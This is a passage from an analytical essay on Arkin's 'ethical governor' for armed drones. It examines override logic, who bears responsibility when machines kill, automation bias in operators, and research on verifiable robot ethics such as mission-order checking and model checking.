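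A more ordinary reason to want a positive override is that the governor will sometimes be wrong. Its map may still show a museum where there is now an arms depot, and an operator who attacks the depot may be acting legally. But he doesn't need the power to break the law to correct a map, because the governor can decide again once it has a fresh sensor reading of the building.

Some prohibitions come from the rules of engagement rather than the law. For example, one rule in the group's tests forbids attacks outside the mission's boundaries, but the commander who drew those boundaries can lawfully move them. Each rule's record already includes its origin, so the software could let the responsible commander change his own rules and reserve the emergency procedure for the laws of war. That would leave very few lawful uses for a general positive override and strengthen the case for leaving it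 out.

### The permission-to-fire table

The design stores the final verdict in a variable called permission-to-fire. The governor sets it to true or false, and an override reverses it:

| Case | Governor's setting | Operator's override | Final setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False | False | False | The weapon does not fire |
| 2 | False | True | True | The operator makes the weapon fire despite the refusal |
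| 3 | True | False | True | The weapon fires because an obligation requires it |
| 4 | True | True | False | The operator stops the weapon |

This is the logical function "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. With G for the governor's setting, O for the override and P for the final permission, the rule is

P = G ⊕ O

Each row is sensible on its own. The difficulty is that O reverses the governor's decision rather than giving a fixed order to "stop" or "fire", and the governor decides again every time the controller proposes an attack.

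Suppose a drone has permission to attack an enemy convoy. The operator sees children in one of the trucks and stops the attack, which sets O to true. The convoy then parks beside a museum, so the governor withdraws its permission. If O is still true, the situation moves from case 4 to case 2 in the table, and the operator's stop command becomes permission to fire, even though the operator and the governor both oppose the attack.

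This hazard is an inference from the table. Arkin and colleagues do not specify whether the override signal stays on after the operator gives the command, and nobody has reported such a failure. But nothing in the table prevents it, and the two-key rule might not either. If the software requires the second key only for overrides issued during a refusal, it would not require one here, because the operator issued his command while the governor was permitting the attack.

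A momentary signal would make the problem rarer, but it could still occur if the operator and the governor reacted to the same event. For example, both might detect the convoy approaching the museum, and the governor might withdraw permission half a second before the operator's stop command arrives over a satellite link. The command would then reverse the governor's refusal, unless the software detected that the second key was missing and rejected the command.

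The usual remedy would be to have separate signals for the two commands. Let S be true when anyone has ordered a stop, and R be true when two authorised people have completed a positive override. The rule becomes

P = (G ∨ R) ∧ ¬S

In words, the weapon may fire if the governor permits it or two people have authorised it, but never while a stop is in force. The two rules give the same results in all four of the cases that Arkin and colleagues list, as long as the override in case 2 is a two-person release and the one in case 4 is a stop. They differ when the governor changes its mind:

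| Event | Governor | Stop signal | Exclusive-or rule | Rule under which a stop always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drone identifies the convoy | Permits | Off | Can fire | Can fire |
| The operator sees children and orders a stop | Permits | On | Cannot fire | Cannot fire |
| The convoy parks beside a museum | Refuses | On | **Can fire** | Cannot fire |
| The operator cancels the stop | Refuses | Off | Cannot fire | Cannot fire |

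Under the exclusive-or rule, the operator in the third row would have to cancel his own stop command to keep the weapon from firing, and few people would think of that in an emergency. The rule can also wrongly block an attack. If two people authorise an attack on a tank beside a museum and the tank drives away from it, the governor begins to permit the attack, but their override is still in force and blocks it.

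Arkin also describes separate signals in Communications of the ACM, where the red button means "don't shoot" and the positive override is a different command. The table may therefore be only a summary of the two overrides, but software that implemented it literally would still be dangerous.

If an order to stop always overrides an order to fire, one frightened operator, or an intruder at his console, could disarm a drone that was protecting soldiers under attack. Requiring a second person to confirm every stop would reduce that risk but delay the stops that save civilians. For most missions the faster stop is better, because nobody can recall a bomb once it is dropped, while soldiers who lose the drone's protection may have other support.

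### From autonomous robot to extension of the soldier

Arkin and colleagues hold that an override turns an autonomous robot into an extension of the soldier, meaning a robot under a human's direct authority. They write that the operator and anyone who authorised the override with him "must accept all responsibility for their actions".

People do seem to assign blame this way. In Arkin's survey, respondents held the soldier most responsible for the lethal errors of a robot that served as his extension, and blamed the robot's designer 31% less for its mistakes than for those of an autonomous robot. But the operator may not bear all of the responsibility, since the robot may still be using its own sensors to identify the target he has ordered it to hit.

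In their 2012 overview, Arkin and colleagues suggest that when the ethical adaptor has locked all of the robot's weapons, operators may similarly be able to unlock them in the field if they explicitly accept responsibility and submit to an external review. The overview does not mention requiring a second key, although returning bombs to a robot that has just killed civilians by mistake could easily be more dangerous than forcing a single shot.

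### Did the advisor change anyone's behaviour?

In the group's published test of the advisor, the experimenter posing as a naive user tried to log in and start two missions based on real events:

| Mission | What happened in reality | What the advisor displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Taliban Muster in Cemetery | In 2006, the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral | An obligation to fire on the targets, and a prohibition on firing at targets near cultural property |
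| Apache Rules the Night | A helicopter crew shot three insurgents planting a bomb, and somebody then instructed the pilot to kill the wounded survivor | The user's obligations concerning prisoners of war and the laws of war |

The advisor passed, but the experimenter already knew what the software was supposed to do and did not have to decide whether to fire on anyone. In the cemetery case, the real soldiers had held their fire without an advisor. The Apache case would have been more interesting to continue, because the pilot probably knew the rule but had been instructed to shoot a wounded man. A useful experiment would have tested whether people who had gone through the advisor's screens were more likely to refuse that instruction.

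Arkin and colleagues had such experiments under way, comparing advised users with unadvised ones, but there is no sign that they published the results. Arkin's final report to the Army, from September 2009, says that the group had "prototyped and demonstrated" the advisor. It lists videos of the advisor and of an operator interface for the governor, but reports no user study. Arkin's project page lists none either, and none of the journal and conference papers in Georgia Tech's *Ronald Craig Arkin*, a publication list that runs to April 2026, has a title that describes one. The list includes a 2017 evaluation of an ethical governor, but for a robot that mediates between patients and their caregivers. The experiments may have failed, produced nothing worth publishing or run out of money when the grant ended.

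Arkin and Wagner later returned to weapons. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) proposes a score for how ready a weapon is to comply with the law and with further ethical standards. Their co-authors included two researchers at Lockheed Martin, an American arms manufacturer, and the work received funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The score would combine the difficulty of a mission, the weapon's capabilities and its behaviour in many simulated variations of that mission. The paper reuses the example of the convoy between the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi. The method evaluates the weapon, so it would not measure whether an operator had read the advisor's screens or would use an override wisely.

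The closest published experiments on people, which Wagner co-authored, give some reason for concern. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants identified enemy combatants and civilians in a simulation and decided whether to kill. A robot then gave its opinion, and the participants could change their minds. According to UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI*, their first choices were right about 70% of the time, but after the robot's unreliable advice, their final choices were right only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike, and interviews suggested that they took the task seriously. It made no measurable difference whether the robot was physically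 present or on a screen.

The robot gave opinions about targets and did not explain rules, so this was not a test of the responsibility advisor, but the result is still relevant to both overrides. If people give up correct judgements this readily, an operator who has rightly spotted a civilian may not press the stop button when the governor permits the attack. The negative override is only useful if the operator trusts his own judgement over the machine's when they disagree. He may also accept a mistaken refusal, though that is normally less harmful.

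### Stop commands in existing weapons

Some weapons already depend on an operator who can stop them. Arkin and colleagues describe one way of keeping people accountable for armed drones, "command by negation", which they take from a 2003 article by J. Klein. A human monitors the weapon's choice of targets and its attacks, and the weapon fires unless the human overrides it.

In practice, operators have failed to use an override. In Scientific American's *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots*, Heather Roff, who studies ethics and military technology, discusses friendly-fire incidents in which operators saw a message on the screen that the weapon would fire unless they acted. They had the authority to stop it and apparently a working means of doing so, but they didn't stop it in the short time they had. Roff attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to go along with what an automated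 system proposes.

With other weapons, people make the decision earlier. CNAS (2021), a report from an American think tank, describes an attack as a sequence of steps such as finding a target, identifying it, choosing when to fire and guiding the weapon to it. The US military has fielded systems that perform all of these steps autonomously, including munitions that control their own behaviour to some degree after a human fires them. After launch, a stop command can work only if the munition can receive it and still has time to turn away or disarm itself.

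Arkin's governor would improve on command by negation for the attacks it refuses, because those attacks don't happen even if the operator is distracted or asleep. But when it permits an attack, the drone fires unless somebody intervenes, much like the weapons Roff describes. Although the operator can stop the attack instantly, the design sets no minimum delay between the governor's permission and the shot, so there may not be time to intervene. A ten-second pause would help an attentive operator, though the governor would have to check the attack again before the weapon fired, in case the target had moved.

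## Does an override make the operator responsible?

Arkin and colleagues argue that people who override the governor must accept all responsibility for what the robot then does. This is fair only if accepting responsibility can make someone responsible. Two philosophers had already given reasons to doubt that anyone can be responsible for what an autonomous machine does.

### The responsibility gap

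According to Matthias (2004) in *The responsibility gap*, a person can be fairly blamed only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose a different course. With an ordinary machine, the instructions show who had control. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the ordinary understanding of how to use a candle doesn't cover explosions.

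Machines that learn while they work upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since delivery. Some learning methods also work by trial and error, so their mistakes are part of the method, not a defect that somebody failed to remove. Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap, in which nobody had enough control to deserve blame. He doesn't think society can realistically give up such machines.

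In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about weapons. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did this would face a war-crimes trial. The programmers may have warned the military that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and if it has learned from experience, it may make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Putting the machine on trial would be pointless unless punishment could make it suffer.

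That leaves the commander, who knew the risk when he sent the aircraft out. Sparrow accepts holding the commander responsible for weapons that are merely unpredictable, such as artillery shells that may land off target. But if the aircraft chooses its own targets, he argues, the commander would be punished for a choice he did not control. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to take the blame. He concludes that using these weapons would be wrong, because killing people when nobody can answer for their deaths treats them "like vermin". He accepts that nobody may be responsible for an occasional accident, but objects to weapons for which this is typical.

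This argument depends largely on what it means for a machine to choose. Even if the commander did not control the choice, he may be to blame for releasing a machine that could make it, much as the owner of a vicious dog is to blame for letting it loose in a playground. But he would be guilty of recklessness, not of murdering the prisoners. If the aircraft had passed thorough tests and usually harmed fewer civilians than human pilots did, sending it might not even have been reckless. In that case, the prisoners would have been wrongfully killed even though no human had done anything wrong.

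### What a recorded acceptance adds

Arkin and colleagues disagree with Sparrow that the problem is insoluble. They want people to accept responsibility explicitly at several points:

- Commanders authorise the system for a particular mission.
- Anyone who overrides the governor accepts responsibility for doing so.
- The authors of the rules of engagement answer for the rules, and the people who turn them into code answer for the translation.
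- The military verifies that only its own personnel, and not civilian operators, are in charge of the system.

They also point out that cruise missiles already have some autonomy, yet people do not generally consider them unethical. They concede that it would be naive to expect the responsibility advisor to solve every problem of responsibility.

This reply deals with part of Matthias's argument. He distinguishes neural networks from systems with explicit rules, which people can inspect and correct at any time. The governor's rules are explicit, so if a badly written prohibition lets the drone attack a hospital, investigators can find the rule and the person who wrote it.

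However, the governor relies on perception software, and Matthias calls neural networks black boxes because people can test them but cannot read what they have stored. If a network mistakes mourners for fighters, every signature may be valid even though no signer knew about the error or could have prevented it. The person who set the certainty threshold comes closest to being responsible. By choosing 0.90, he accepted that some targets that passed would be misidentified, but he did not choose to attack these mourners.

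A signature is useful evidence that somebody received a warning and had a choice, but it cannot give that person knowledge or control they lacked. Signing for a hire car doesn't make the driver responsible for a crash caused by a mechanic who damaged the brakes.

### Four possible outcomes

What an override does to responsibility depends on whether the governor was right and whether the operator overruled it. In the table, someone is causally answerable if he contributed to the result, morally answerable if he deserves blame, and legally answerable if a court or a military authority could act against him:

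| Outcome | Causally answerable | Morally answerable | Legally answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people override a correct refusal, and the drone kills patients in a clinic | Both key holders | Both, and any superior who pressed them to fire | Both, if they had the required intent and knowledge. Their superior too, if he ordered the attack |
| Two people override a false refusal, and the drone destroys an arms depot that the map shows as a museum | Both key holders | Nobody for the lawful result, but both for recklessness if they had no evidence against the map | Normally nobody for a war crime, though the military might discipline them |
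| The governor permits an attack on mourners, and the operator doesn't stop it | Developers, the people who set the threshold, the commander, and the operator if he could have intervened | Anyone who was careless or ignored a visible error | Possibly no individual, though the state may owe compensation |
| The operator accepts a false refusal, and an enemy gun kills soldiers the drone could have protected | The enemy, and the people whose rule or map caused the refusal | Anyone who carelessly caused the refusal or failed to correct it | Usually nobody, unless someone neglected a duty |

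Arkin's argument is strongest in the clinic case. The key holders knew about the clinic because the governor had warned them, and they had control because they could have left its refusal in place. But they aren't responsible for everything, and their accepting responsibility doesn't remove it from others. If a developer knew that the software underestimated the bomb's blast and said nothing, he shares the blame for deaths outside the predicted area.

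The key holders might also have believed a false report that the clinic was empty. Under the Rome Statute, this mistake of fact would excuse them if it meant they lacked the intent or knowledge the crime requires. Whether they deserve moral blame depends on how carefully they checked the report.

The arms depot case shows that a good result cannot settle whether an override was justified. A recent photograph of ammunition being unloaded would have given the key holders a good reason to distrust the map. If they had no such evidence, they risked killing museum visitors and were lucky that none were there. Disciplining them would still be reasonable, because other operators might otherwise learn that they can ignore the governor as long as nothing goes wrong.

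The attack on the mourners comes closest to Sparrow's problem. An operator who saw children on his screen and had ten seconds to press the stop button is to blame for their deaths, but one who saw only symbols labelled "combatant" had little reason to intervene. Sparrow raises the same difficulty about fighter pilots who rely on software to mark other aircraft as friend or foe, because the last human decision may depend entirely on an earlier one by a machine.

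Other people may be at fault for the mourners' deaths. A contractor may have hidden failed tests, or a commander may have used the drone in fog although engineers had tested it only in sunshine. If everyone took reasonable care, no individual may be to blame. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and it may owe compensation for violations. Compensation would help the families, but it would not identify the responsible person Sparrow is looking for.

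War-crimes law mainly punishes unlawful attacks, not decisions to hold fire, so an operator who accepts a false refusal has little legal reason to worry. Under Arkin's design, an override also sends a report to military lawyers, while the paper describes no similar report for a refusal that the operator accepts. An operator who wants to protect his career therefore has a reason to accept doubtful refusals, even if soldiers or civilians die because the drone didn't fire. Reviewing refusals after each mission would reduce this bias. Blaming the operator alone for failing to override a false refusal would be unfair, because the positive override requires a second person, who may be unavailable.

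### Command responsibility

A commander who knowingly orders a drone to attack civilians commits a crime, just as he would if he used a rifle. Command responsibility instead covers crimes his subordinates commit. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty of crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them, stop them or refer them for prosecution.

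This doctrine doesn't fit a drone very well, because a drone cannot form the intent that a war crime normally requires and so cannot be the guilty subordinate. A commander who carelessly fails to notice that his soldiers are murdering prisoners may be guilty under Article 28, but the article gives prosecutors no clear basis for convicting him if he carelessly fails to notice that his drone keeps mistaking farmers for fighters. National laws on negligence or manslaughter may cover some of these cases.

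The doctrine applies much better to overrides, because the people who turn the keys are subordinates and can commit crimes. Arkin's automatic message to higher authorities may therefore matter more than the operator's typed name. A general who receives a report that two officers overrode a ban on attacking hospitals cannot easily claim he didn't know. If he has effective control over them and does nothing, he may be criminally responsible himself.

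A court can also judge the decision to rely on the governor. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, notes that international courts assess proportionality by the standard of a "reasonable military commander". A reasonable commander might trust a blast estimate that engineers had tested against real explosions, but not one based on the hypothetical figures in Arkin's prototype.

### The operator as a crumple zone

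*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes operators who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. It compares them to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator bears the damage, and this protects the system's reputation.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They were surrounded by visual and audible warnings, and they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogged filters involved in the accident and had chosen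 not to shut down the reactor to fix them.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the coverage focused on the people closest to the controls and paid less attention to those who had designed the control room, managed the plant or regulated it.

The responsibility advisor could have the same effect. Before launch, it records the operator's acceptance of rules he did not write, for a drone whose sensors he cannot inspect. After an unlawful attack, the military could show that he had ticked every box and had a working stop button. This would look like proof of control even if he had only two seconds to react. To understand the mission properly, he would also have needed to know how often the drone mistakes farmers for fighters, and whether it does so more often at dusk.

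Elish's objection is weaker when an operator forces a shot, because he has received a specific warning and had to take deliberate steps to ignore it. Blaming him is then usually fair. The objection is stronger when he fails to stop an attack, because the stop button makes him seem responsible for every shot the governor permits. He has some control if the interface helps him notice errors, but if it only records his name, it shifts blame onto him without giving him any control.

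### How well do people supervise automated systems?

Automation bias, which Roff blamed for operators' failure to stop friendly fire, can persist even when other information contradicts the machine. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it weakens a user's control over AI. Their case studies include air-defence incidents in the US Army and Navy.

Two of the best-known incidents involved the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. A British board of inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found several contributing causes, including the system's criteria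 for classifying missiles and training that had not prepared operators to identify false alarms. It also thought that the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot crew decided to fire, but many of the conditions behind that decision were outside their control.

As described earlier, Holbrook and colleagues found that a robot's unreliable advice made people's decisions about whom to kill less accurate. Larger studies suggest the effect depends on who receives the advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task in a national security setting. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to relying on an algorithm. Those who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If the same pattern holds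 for soldiers, a short introduction to the governor could make operators more confident in it without helping them find its mistakes.

In May 2025, researchers ran a survey experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 members of the public. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One (2026) that the study suggested training could reduce automation bias, but that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". A survey also cannot reproduce the pressure on a Patriot crew that thinks a missile is about to hit it.

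People can also trust a machine too little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people responded too weakly to an AI's predictions, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. An operator might therefore override a correct refusal because he overrates his own view of the target, and later fail to examine an attack that the governor permits. The participants judged factual claims and no lives were at stake, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about weapons.

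Soldiers may show similar distrust. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes a study in which soldiers became more sceptical of AI advice when the stakes were high, though explanations changed this. Another reader wondered whether the soldiers had behaved differently because researchers were watching them. Readers' comments are too weak a basis for designing a weapon, but the possibility is worth testing.

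If most well-trained operators would miss the same error in the same conditions, it is hard to blame the one who happened to be on duty. The people who assigned the almost impossible task are more responsible, especially if earlier tests had shown how often operators failed.

### Control without a hand on the button

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the political debate over autonomous weapons, where it usually means that people should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to define it precisely enough for engineers to use. They argue that a human in the loop is not enough, because that person may lack the information, time or ability to make a real decision. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

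Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the first condition tracking. The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the relevant facts, including when circumstances change. If children at the target are a reason not to attack, the system must hold fire when children are there, and it must be able to tell when they are not. A system can appear to meet this condition while responding to the wrong thing. They describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. Arkin's governor had a similar weakness when it spared a funeral only because it was near a cemetery.

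The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, how its use may affect the world, and that others may justifiably blame him for the consequences. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control his car when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive.

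Tracing gives investigators a better way to examine the attack on the mourners. Instead of looking only at the operator's last two seconds, they can ask who approved the drone for use in those conditions and what that person knew about its errors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that a pilot who works with an automatic collision-avoidance system should check in advance, or have someone else check, that it will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. The system's designers must make such checks possible. By this standard, a military fails in its duty before the mission begins if it gives an operator a stop button but no information about the drone's error rates.

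A governor can also disobey its operator and still be under human control in this sense. It can satisfy the tracking condition by following the relevant reasons of other people, such as legislators or designers, instead of the operator's. When the governor blocks an order to bomb a clinic, it may be following the reasons of the states that agreed to protect hospitals. The definition leaves open whose reasons should count when people disagree. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system under meaningful human control can still pursue bad goals.

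Their account still leaves some gaps in responsibility. A weapon may satisfy both conditions to a reasonable standard and still make a rare, unforeseeable mistake. Tracing would then lead to people who understood the weapon and took proper care, and it would be unfair to treat them as criminals.

### Signing for the weapon in advance

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for an autonomous weapon in advance, which they call "blank check" responsibility. The idea has some appeal, because people do take on obligations for events they don't control, as when someone guarantees a friend's loan. A defence minister could promise to explain any wrongful attack to the victims' families, compensate them, and resign if the weapon failed badly. Making that promise could also make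 the minister more careful about approving the weapon.

But promising to answer for a death does not make someone guilty of it. If the friend obtained the loan by fraud, the guarantor may have to repay it, but he has not committed the fraud. Likewise, the minister cannot make himself a murderer by signing a form. Someone who accepts an unreasonable risk can deserve blame, but the blame comes from his decision and what he knew when he made it.

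Devitt develops a more detailed form of advance acceptance, the advance control directive. Before an autonomous weapon operates beyond human supervision, a commander signs a document that states what it may do. The document is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. Devitt thinks this could help with machines that act too fast for people to follow, and with slow ones, such as underwater surveillance vehicles, whose supervisors get bored and stop paying attention. Training simulations would slow down the fast machines and speed up the slow ones so that commanders could study the machines' decisions at a human pace.

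The directive would have nine parts. They would describe the machine, the conditions it needs, the missions it may carry out, the legal framework, and the commander's goals and tolerance for risk. They would also assign responsibility for each function, set safety procedures, explain how to recover a damaged machine and specify the records it must keep. For a drone that hunts convoys, the directive might forbid flights in fog and state that the manufacturer is responsible for the navigation software and the commander for the boundaries of the kill zone.

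This goes well beyond the responsibility advisor's checkboxes. The commander would work with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts, and would have to understand probabilities and the machine's limits. Devitt argues that the commander also needs full information, because someone who receives only selected facts cannot decide autonomously and so cannot bear moral responsibility for the decision. If a contractor left failed tests out of the briefing, the commander's signature would not protect the contractor.

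The medical precedent is not very encouraging. Devitt reports extensive evidence that advance care directives have failed to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and the choices are hard to foresee. She also warns that making these decisions can turn into a box-ticking ritual. She hopes that directives may work better for machines, since designers can limit what a machine does and it cannot change its mind about the agreement. But that rigidity is also dangerous, because a drone may apply its directive when the commander would have made an exception, whereas a doctor may notice that a patient's situation is not one the patient had in mind. The analogy is also weak on consent, because a patient accepts risks to himself, while a commander accepts risks on behalf of people who have not agreed to them.

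Devitt suggests that, as a general rule, senior commanders should understand the directive for each system under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for its use. She expects them to work from summaries of the key decisions and limits. A general with fifty systems would have to approve fifty summaries. Unless he had time to question the people who wrote them, he would be in much the same position as an operator clicking through the advisor's screens.

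## What other refusing machines have been built, and can their behaviour be proved?

Arkin's governor checks each attack just before the shot. Other researchers have designed systems that check the mission orders before launch, or robots that predict the results of their actions. Some have also proved mathematically that a robot's software always makes the choice its designers want. Most of this work used simulations or small laboratory robots, and much of it did not involve weapons.

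### Orders that a commander and a robot can both read

The Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university in California, has worked on robot submarines since the early 1990s. Its first, Phoenix, used a form of logic meant to replace a captain's reasoning. This worked at sea, but *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) reports that the experience convinced the researchers that nobody could, in general, prove such reasoning correct for a given mission. For the next submarine, Aries, they used a finite-state machine, a fixed list of tasks with a rule for what to do after each one. They could then check every possible course of a mission.

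Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013), in *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, give this example:

1. Search area A. If the search succeeds, go to task 2, otherwise to task 3.
2. Take a sample in area A. If this succeeds, go to task 3, otherwise to task 5.
3. Search area B, then go to task 4 whatever the result.
4. Meet a second vehicle in area C, then go to task 5 whatever the result.
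5. Return to the recovery position.

Each task either succeeds or fails, so the mission can unfold in only 18 ways, and an officer could check them all by hand. The orders are in structured text that he can read and software can translate into commands for different robots. Brutzman and colleagues want him to approve the orders and accept legal responsibility for any mistakes in them. That is fairer than asking an operator to sign for a drone he cannot inspect, because the officer knows what the robot will do after every success or failure, although he still doesn't know whether its sensors will recognise a success correctly.

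The researchers then attached constraints to the tasks, such as staying outside a hazardous area or finishing within a time window. Each constraint must be answerable with yes or no. In the 2013 version, breaking a constraint counts as failing the task, so the robot follows its orders for a failure. By 2018 the group had added a third outcome, "exception", which lets a commander write separate instructions, such as waiting for further orders, for a possible violation.

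In a 2013 test of these constraints, the program prompted a person before each task to type whether ethical execution was possible. When he typed "no" for area A, the program skipped the search, displayed "Unethical command" and moved on to area B. A second "no" ended the mission. This shows that the orders respond correctly to a violation, but a human supplied the judgement that a robot would need in the field. A submarine could probably use its sensors to detect whether it was inside a forbidden zone. It would be much harder to determine whether a boat has civilians on board.

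Brutzman and colleagues point out that there are few civilians underwater, which makes distinction and proportionality easier than on land. In their example of a dilemma, an enemy submarine escapes into a protected marine reserve. The robot would either abort its mission or ask its commanders what to do.

The 2020 report, written with the arms manufacturer Raytheon, describes four simulated missions. In the first three, robots recover a sailor who has fallen overboard, track a lifeboat and defend a merchant ship against pirates. In the fourth, they protect a fleet from an enemy that makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's electronic signals. Robots that react immediately to the signals attack the hospital ship, which is a war crime. In a second version of this mission, the robots' orders require them to identify the ship and have a human confirm the result before using lethal force,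 so they hold fire.

The comparison shows why human confirmation matters, but the researchers wrote both versions and knew about the deception. A human who sees only the same false signals as the robot might confirm the attack. Brutzman and colleagues also let supervisors give some authorisations in advance, for robots that may lose contact, but these cannot protect against a deception that nobody foresaw.

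The Naval Postgraduate School also wants software to reject bad orders before launch. It converts each mission into a list of logical relationships and runs queries on them. According to the school's project page, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, whose latest dated entry is from March 2022, the existing queries list the tasks, find the first one and look for loops, while future queries are meant to check whether a mission contains the ethical constraints it needs. In December 2020 an outside developer demonstrated a program that exhaustively tests variations of a mission.

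These checks could therefore reject an order that sends a robot around in circles but pass a clear and consistent order to sink a hospital ship. A commander would have to notice that the order contained no rule against sinking one. According to the abstract of a 2022 workshop paper on the same page, the method ensures that missions comply with ethical constraints. That claim seems premature until the software can detect a missing constraint. The school's 2020 plans also called for massive testing in virtual environments and field experiments before commanders approved such robots as qualified.

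### A robot that predicts harm

Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a consequence engine, which simulates each action a robot could take and estimates who would come to harm. It also simulates the movements of people and other robots, so it can predict when someone will get hurt if the robot does nothing.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, explain the idea with the example of a person walking towards a hole. The engine gives an outcome 0 points if the person stays safe, 4 if the robot collides with them and 10 if they fall in. If every action leaves the person equally safe, the robot carries on with its task. Otherwise it may choose only among the actions least dangerous to the person. The robot normally avoids collisions, but it would bump into someone to keep them out of the hole.

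Winfield's group tested this with e-pucks, which are small, fairly simple robots. One e-puck had the consequence engine and tried to reach a target without falling into a hole. Others played the humans and moved towards the hole, but turned aside if the first robot got in their way. With one "human", the robot prevented the fall in every run. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The result depended on noise, on which "human" moved first and on whether the robot had time to reach both, so a low rescue rate doesn't necessarily mean that the engine selected the wrong action.

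A weapon could use such predictions to detect that a bus will reach the target before the bomb does, even though the road is empty now. Simulation is less useful for other legal questions, because it can estimate where a man will walk but not whether he has decided to surrender. The engine would also need reliable assumptions about how frightened people move, and Dennis and Fisher note in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) that the Bristol engines used simplified ones.

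The engine also treats rules differently from Arkin's governor. For the governor, a prohibition is inviolable, while the engine will break the rule against collisions to avoid something worse. That makes sense for a robot that can only bump into people. In a weapon, the same scoring might permit an attack on a clinic because the simulation predicted more deaths elsewhere if the weapon held its fire. (Vanderelst and Winfield's Nao robots came from the same line of research.)

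### Proving what the machine will choose

A robot that behaves well in a thousand tests may still fail the next one. Model checking is meant to rule this out. A program called a model checker explores every state that the robot's software can reach and looks for one that violates a stated property. If it finds none, the property holds for all possible runs of the model, including those nobody tested.

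Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rewrote the consequence engine so that a model checker could examine it. The physical world has too many states to explore, so they replaced it with a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot and two humans started along one side. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

The model checker confirmed that the robot always reached its target. It could not confirm that the humans never fell into the hole, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and a human and the robot had no safe way across. The researchers therefore proved a weaker property about each human:

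□[(B(danger) ∧ B(path)) → □¬B(fallen)]

Here □ means "always" and B means "the robot believes". The formula means that if the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it will never come to believe that they have fallen in.

This held for both humans, which surprised the researchers a little because they expected the robot to sometimes have to choose between two people it could reach. It never did, because it always began by moving to the same far corner. They write that the outcome would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among equally good squares. The proof was correct, but it depended on a detail of the grid unrelated to ethics.

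A related system, Ethan, is more relevant to refusal. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built it for emergencies in which an unmanned aircraft's normal procedures no longer work. Planning software generates several plans and labels each with the principles it would violate, such as avoiding collisions with people or following the Rules of the Air (the traffic rules for pilots). An ethical policy ranks these violations by seriousness, which can vary with context, and Ethan uses this ranking to pick a plan.

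The researchers used model checking to prove that if Ethan selects a plan that violates a principle, it does so only because all the other available plans are worse. If v(p) is the seriousness of the violations that the agent believes plan p involves, with 0 for none, the property can be written as

□[(selected(p) ∧ v(p) > 0) → v(q) ≥ v(p) for every other available plan q]

(The ≥ sign allows for two plans to be equally bad.) The agent therefore picks a plan it believes to be unethical only if it believes every option is unethical, and then it picks the least bad.

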